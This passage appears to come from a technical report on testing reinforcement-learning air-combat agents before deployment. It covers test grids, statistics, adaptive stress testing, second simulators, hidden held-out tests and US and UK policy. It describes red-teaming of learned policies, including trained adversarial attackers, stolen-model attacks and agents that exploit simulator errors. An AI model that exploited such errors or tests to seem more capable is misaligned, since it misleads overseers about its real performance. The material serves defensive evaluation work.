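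In 14 scenarios over five flights, the filter enforced limits on altitude, acceleration and the area in which the aircraft could fly. The pilot tried to break these limits and failed every time. This is good evidence of safe flight under human control. But no enemy took part, and Singletary and colleagues did not use the filter with a learned combat agent in these flights.

A safety filter could make an agent easier to beat. For example, an enemy could try "Dive and Chase", the tactic used by Han and colleagues' agent, against an agent whose filter makes it pull up near the minimum altitude. A filter that intervenes gradually may be harder to exploit.

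The filter also changes how the aircraft responds to the policy's commands, as the wrong controller did in Sun and Tan's experiment. A filter that rarely intervenes should do much less harm, but measuring that harm requires fights with the filter switched on.

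## How to design a test programme before deployment

A test programme should start with cheap simulated fights and end with real flights, so that testers can reject a weak policy before it takes up pilots' time or endangers an aircraft. Each test in the table checks something that the tests above it don't.

| Test | Question | Main cost | Result that should stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single swaps | Which single change can the policy not handle? | Hundreds or thousands of simulated fights | A confirmed win rate below the agreed minimum |
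| Combined changes | Do changes that are tolerable alone become harmful together? | Thousands or tens of thousands of simulated fights | The same, for any combination likely in service |
| Automated search | Which rare series of ordinary events leads to disaster? | Many more fights, and a model of how likely each event is | A crash or similar failure more likely than the agreed limit |
| Trained attackers | Can an enemy who has studied the policy beat it? | From hours on a few processor cores to thousands of GPU-days | An attacker that wins reliably with resources an enemy could have |
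| Human opponents | Can people find tactics that the programs missed? | Expert pilots and realistic cockpits | A winning tactic that pilots can repeat and teach |
| Flight | Do the real sensors and aircraft behave as in the simulator? | Aircraft, safety crews and airspace | A broken safety limit, or an unexplained difference from simulation |

The limits depend on how the agent will be used, since an air force can tolerate more failures from an opponent in a training simulator than from an armed aircraft. Testers should set the limits before the first test, because they may be tempted to relax one that the policy has narrowly missed. If developers retrain the policy after a failure, testing should start again from the first row. For example, Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner coped with the attacker but could no longer play against a normal blocker.

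### Sixty combinations

Suppose a tester wants to evaluate a beyond-visual-range combat agent under 4 sensor settings, against 5 opponents and with 3 missile models. The sensor settings might be the radar used in training, one with half the range, one with delayed readings and one that loses the enemy for ten seconds at a time. This gives 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations, or cells. One cell reproduces the training conditions, nine differ from it in one component, and the other 50 combine two or three changes.

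Testing only the nine single swaps could miss a serious weakness. Suppose the agent needs 20 seconds to evade a missile and normally detects it at 40 km, which gives it 50 seconds if the missile flies at 800 m/s. Halving the detection range cuts this to 25 seconds, and raising the missile's speed to 1,200 m/s cuts it to 33 seconds. The agent can cope with either change alone, but both together leave it only 17 seconds.

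Testers can measure such an interaction by running the agent with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. If its win rate falls from 80% to 72% with the shorter range and to 74% with the faster missile, adding the two losses gives an expected 66% with both. A measured rate of 45% would mean that the combination lowers the win rate by another 21 percentage points. With 100 fights in each of the four conditions, the standard error of this 21-point estimate is 9 points, and 400 fights per condition would halve it.

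The number of cells grows quickly as testers add components. Five components with four settings each make 1,024 cells, but a well-chosen set of 16 cells includes every possible pair of settings. This approach is called combinatorial testing, and the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists it among its examples of recent test methods. A set chosen to cover only pairs can miss failures that need three particular settings at once. When there are only 60 cells, testers can usually test all of them.

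### How many fights to run

At a true win rate of 50%, 100 fights per cell give a 95% margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, and 960 give about ±3. The whole grid of 60 cells needs 6,000 fights for the wider margin or 57,600 for the narrower one. If each fight lasts five minutes and a detailed simulator runs no faster than real time, this takes 500 or 4,800 processor-hours.

Some cells will have low measured win rates by chance. If the agent's true win rate were 80% in all 60 cells, the lowest measured rate would average about 71% with 100 fights per cell. Each rate has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of 60 independent results is typically about 2.3 standard errors below the true value. With 960 fights per cell, the lowest rate would average about 77%.

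Testers must rerun low-scoring cells on fresh starting positions before calling them weaknesses. For example, they could run 100 fights in every cell and then another 400 in each cell that scored below 75%. If every true rate is 80%, about five cells will need a rerun, which adds 2,000 fights. A cell with a true rate of 65% has about a 2% chance of scoring at least 75% and not being rerun. Testers should judge the rerun cells by the new fights alone. They chose these cells for their low first scores, so including those scores would make the agent look worse than it is.

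In the first round, all 60 cells should use the same 100 starting positions. As with paired opponent tests, this makes differences between cells easier to detect. But if these positions happen to favour the agent, all 60 results will be too high, so the average over 6,000 fights is less precise than it would be with 6,000 different starts. Shared starts also tend to make the lowest cell less extreme than in the calculation above, which assumes independent results.

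Testers should report both the average and the worst confirmed cell. An agent that wins 82% of its fights in each of 59 cells and 20% in the last one still averages 81%, and an enemy may be able to create the conditions in that last cell. A scripted agent flown through the same grid shows which cells are hard for any agent. Training a specialist for each of the 60 cells would take a lot of computation, but testers could train them for the worst two or three to find out whether retraining would help.

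The developers should also train several policies with the same method and different random seeds. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to account for the fact that repeated training on the same inputs can produce different models. Testing five policies with 100 fights per cell takes 30,000 fights. If only one of the five does well, the developers may still release it, but they shouldn't expect the next update to pass.

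Choosing the best of the five policies creates another bias. If all five truly win 80% of fights in a cell and each is tested on 100 fights, the highest of their five scores will average about 85%. Developers should therefore choose the policy on one set of fights and measure its performance on another.

### Searching for rare failures

An agent with a high win rate may still have rare accidents, such as flying into the ground during a dive. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely series of events that leads to such a failure. A search program chooses everything that the simulator normally leaves to chance, such as sensor errors, while the tested policy stays fixed. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to find near-collisions in simulations of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

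1. At each step, the search program picks a disturbance $x_t$, such as a lost radar scan.
2. It receives the reward $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, where $p$ is the probability of that disturbance in state $s_t$. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost it more.
3. If the fight ends without the failure, the program receives a penalty that grows with the agent's distance from failing, such as its lowest altitude.
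4. Over many fights, tree search or reinforcement learning finds disturbances that earn a higher total reward.

For a fight that ends in failure, the total reward is $\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, the log probability of the whole series. The program therefore favours the most likely failure it can find.

Suppose the radar loses each scan with probability 0.05, and the agent crashes if it loses five particular scans in a row. That crash happens about once in 3.2 million fights. The agent also crashes if it loses two particular scans while the enemy makes a sharp turn that occurs in 2% of fights. This second crash has probability $0.05^2 \times 0.02$, or one in 20,000. The search should rank it higher because its log-probability is −9.9, compared with −15.0 for the first. The 6,000 random fights in the grid would have only a 26% chance of producing the second crash.

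The probability of one series is a lower bound on the probability of the failure, because other series may lead to the same crash. If the agreed limit is one crash in 100,000 fights, a single series with a probability of one in 20,000 is enough to stop the release. If the search finds no crash, the policy may be safe, or the search may have been too short.

The result of adaptive stress testing also depends on the assumed probabilities. If a real radar tends to lose scans in long gaps, five losses in a row may be far more common than calculated. An attacker trained to beat the agent doesn't depend on these probabilities, because it isn't penalised for unlikely behaviour. Training one helps testers find what an enemy could do deliberately, in addition to the failures that adaptive stress testing identifies as likely without an enemy.

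The manual also lists fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program random or malformed inputs. Fuzz testing a frozen policy takes very little compute because testers don't have to simulate whole fights. They could feed the policy missing values, contradictory readings and numbers outside the training range, and look for sudden changes in its actions. Such a test might have exposed the drone interceptor's problem with its time input before the first flight.

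### A second simulator

An agent can learn to exploit errors in its simulator, such as a missile that always loses its target after a certain turn. Tests in that simulator will then overstate the agent's ability. Testers can expose the problem by running the frozen policy in a second simulator built independently of the first. This is a form of differential testing, in which testers give two programs the same inputs and investigate any differences in the results.

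A scripted agent is also a useful reference when comparing results between simulators. Suppose the learned agent wins 75% of its fights in the first simulator and 55% in the second, while the scripted agent wins 40% and 38%. The second simulator is barely harder for the scripted agent, so the learned agent has probably overfitted to some feature of the first. Testers can then swap the flight, radar and missile models one at a time to find which causes the drop.

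Testers should compare win rates between the two simulators rather than individual fights. Pope and colleagues found that tiny numerical differences between graphics processors could reverse the outcome of a fight, so the same start will often lead to different fights in two simulators. Testers should also check whether failures found by a search or a trained attacker occur in the second simulator. An attack that works in only one simulator may rely on a simulator error, but testers need measurements from real equipment to be sure which simulator is wrong.

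A second simulator helps only if it is independent of the first. If both use the same flight model or the same intelligence estimate of an enemy missile, they share its errors. Building a complete second simulator may cost more than running all the simulated fights. A cheaper option is to have another team write only the radar and missile models, since these are hard to check against real enemy equipment. For the aircraft itself, running even a few standard manoeuvres in two flight models can reveal a large error, such as the turning error that the drone interceptor's developers discovered only after their flights.

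### Attackers and pilots

It makes sense to begin with attacks that need little computation and may take only hours. If one succeeds, the developers have a reason to stop the release. If they all fail, testers should use more computation and try different attack methods, up to the limit of a likely enemy's resources. They should run each method several times, since a single run can get stuck.

Pilots should have enough time to learn the agent's weaknesses. Six pilots who each fly 20 fights of ten minutes need 20 hours in the simulator. Comparing the agent's win rate in their first ten fights with its win rate in their last ten shows whether they are finding any. If the agent wins 80% of the 60 early fights and 60% of the 60 late ones, the drop of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 8 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because fights by the same pilot are not independent.

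Some pilots should study recordings of the agent beforehand, including its defeats by trained attackers, and try to copy the winning tactics. Others should start without this information so that they look for new ones. Giving every pilot the same briefing may only confirm the known weakness.

### What a few flights can show

Flights provide too few trials to rule out occasional failures. If the true failure rate is $f$, the probability of $n$ independent successes in a row is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the results still allow at 95% confidence:

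$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an agent succeeds in all 27 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate, $f$, is about 10.5%, so it could still fail about once in ten attempts. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

The X-62A's 27 intercepts do not support the 10.5% limit, because the number of attempts is unknown. Attempts on the same flight also share weather, equipment and perhaps target behaviour. In the extreme case where all attempts on a flight succeed or fail together, the eight flights would count as only eight trials, and the limit would be 31% even if all of them had succeeded.

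Testers can also use each flight to check the simulator. Before the flight, they use the simulator to predict the sensor delay, the aircraft's turn rate and how closely it will pass the target. If the measurements match the predictions, the thousands of simulated fights become better evidence. If they do not, the testers should correct the simulator and rerun the grid, even if the flight succeeded. Each flight should also include at least one condition in which the simulated agent did badly, provided that the safety pilot can handle a failure.

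Uncrewed aircraft allow more dangerous tests. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly because failures of these systems carry different risks to human life. Testers could then, for example, examine flight close to the ground, where Han and colleagues' agent trapped its opponent. CNAS also cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, which is a reason to report missions completed and aircraft lost as well as win rates.

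### Who keeps the held-out tests

A held-out condition becomes less useful as a test each time developers use its results to improve the agent. Suppose they try 20 versions of a policy against a held-out opponent, each with a true win rate of 70%. With 400 fights per version, the best score will average about 74%. More fights would shrink this overestimate. But the developers may also choose a version that exploits a real habit of the test opponent, so the policy can become fitted to that opponent without training against it. More fights against the same opponent would not reveal this.

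The Department of Defense manual protects tests by keeping an independent dataset hidden from developers, in addition to the ordinary test dataset they share with testers. The hidden dataset must not share examples with the other datasets. It has to include unfamiliar conditions and possible erroneous inputs, and it should grow over time. A reinforcement-learning agent's actions affect what it observes next, so recordings alone cannot fully test it. Testers would instead have to hide the opponents, sensor settings and starting positions from the developers.

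A group that neither built the agent nor depends on its release should keep the hidden test conditions. Developers would give this group a frozen policy, and the group would run the tests and return only a pass or fail. If developers need to know why a policy failed, the group could tell them which condition it failed, but should then replace that condition with a new one. The group should also limit the number of attempts, because even pass-or-fail results reveal something about the hidden conditions if developers can submit hundreds of versions.

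The Pentagon is reorganising this work. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists the organisations to watch after a memorandum of 30 September 2026: the portfolio manager for unmanned systems for technology development and development testing, and Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare for operational testing, training and deployment. This separates developers from operational testers, but the task force has an incentive to pass the systems because it also deploys them. An office without responsibility for deployment would be a better choice for operational testing.

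### Official requirements

The main US rule for autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires realistic testing that provides "sufficient confidence" in a weapon's performance "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The same clause requires enough robustness to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time and place, it must stop or request further input from its operator.

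Swap tests against fixed opponents cannot meet the requirement about adaptive adversaries, but tests against trained attackers and pilots who can learn come much closer. The phrase "realistic and practicable" probably excludes an attacker who changes thousands of pixels individually, but it does not specify whether testers should assume the enemy has a stolen copy of the policy. The rule about stopping an engagement is easier to test, for example by switching off the radar during an attack.

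The Department of Defense previously required measures that "will ensure" performance against adaptive adversaries. Scharre (2023), a researcher at CNAS, calls the new wording softer. It is also more realistic, because no finite number of tests can ensure success against every enemy. However, it gives no confidence level or acceptable failure rate, so each programme has to justify its own.

The directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War until 3 September to update it and ordered yearly reviews. The 2023 version was still current when the president issued the memorandum, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A limited search found no report of a new version by early October 2026, but the Pentagon may have issued one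 without much publicity.

The memorandum also defines a reliable system as one that performs as required "under given conditions", and a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. A high win rate in the training cell is therefore evidence only of reliability. The White House also ordered officials to submit, within 120 days (by 3 October), standard methods for testing national-security AI, and called for a plan that should include an AI test range if funding allows.

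There are still no detailed procedures for testing agents like these. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, in the version that took effect in December 2024, focuses on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, and the department planned to update it once test procedures for such systems had matured. Its rules on hidden datasets and repeated training therefore do not formally bind developers of combat agents trained by reinforcement learning, though the reasons behind them apply equally. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports testing during development.

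The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in their 2023 report *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. They recommended that it appoint a senior leader to champion this testing.

DARPA's SABER programme aims to build a red team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, from DARPA, explains that researchers have usually tested attacks in settings much more controlled than a battlefield, so the operational risks remain largely unknown. According to DARPA's *HR001125S0009 SABER*, the work covers ground and air systems and should produce a framework for operational testing. DARPA's list of known risks includes physical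 patterns that mislead sensors and the theft of models. A red team could train an opponent against a stolen model, which would make SABER's tests similar to the adversarial-policy tests in Go.

The UK counterpart is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It implements the ministry's 2022 principles, which require AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The principles also call for regular reliability testing, particularly when systems learn or enter new contexts. For a combat agent that no longer learns, a new radar or an enemy with new tactics would be a new context, so passing a test under the old conditions should not automatically count as passing under the new ones.
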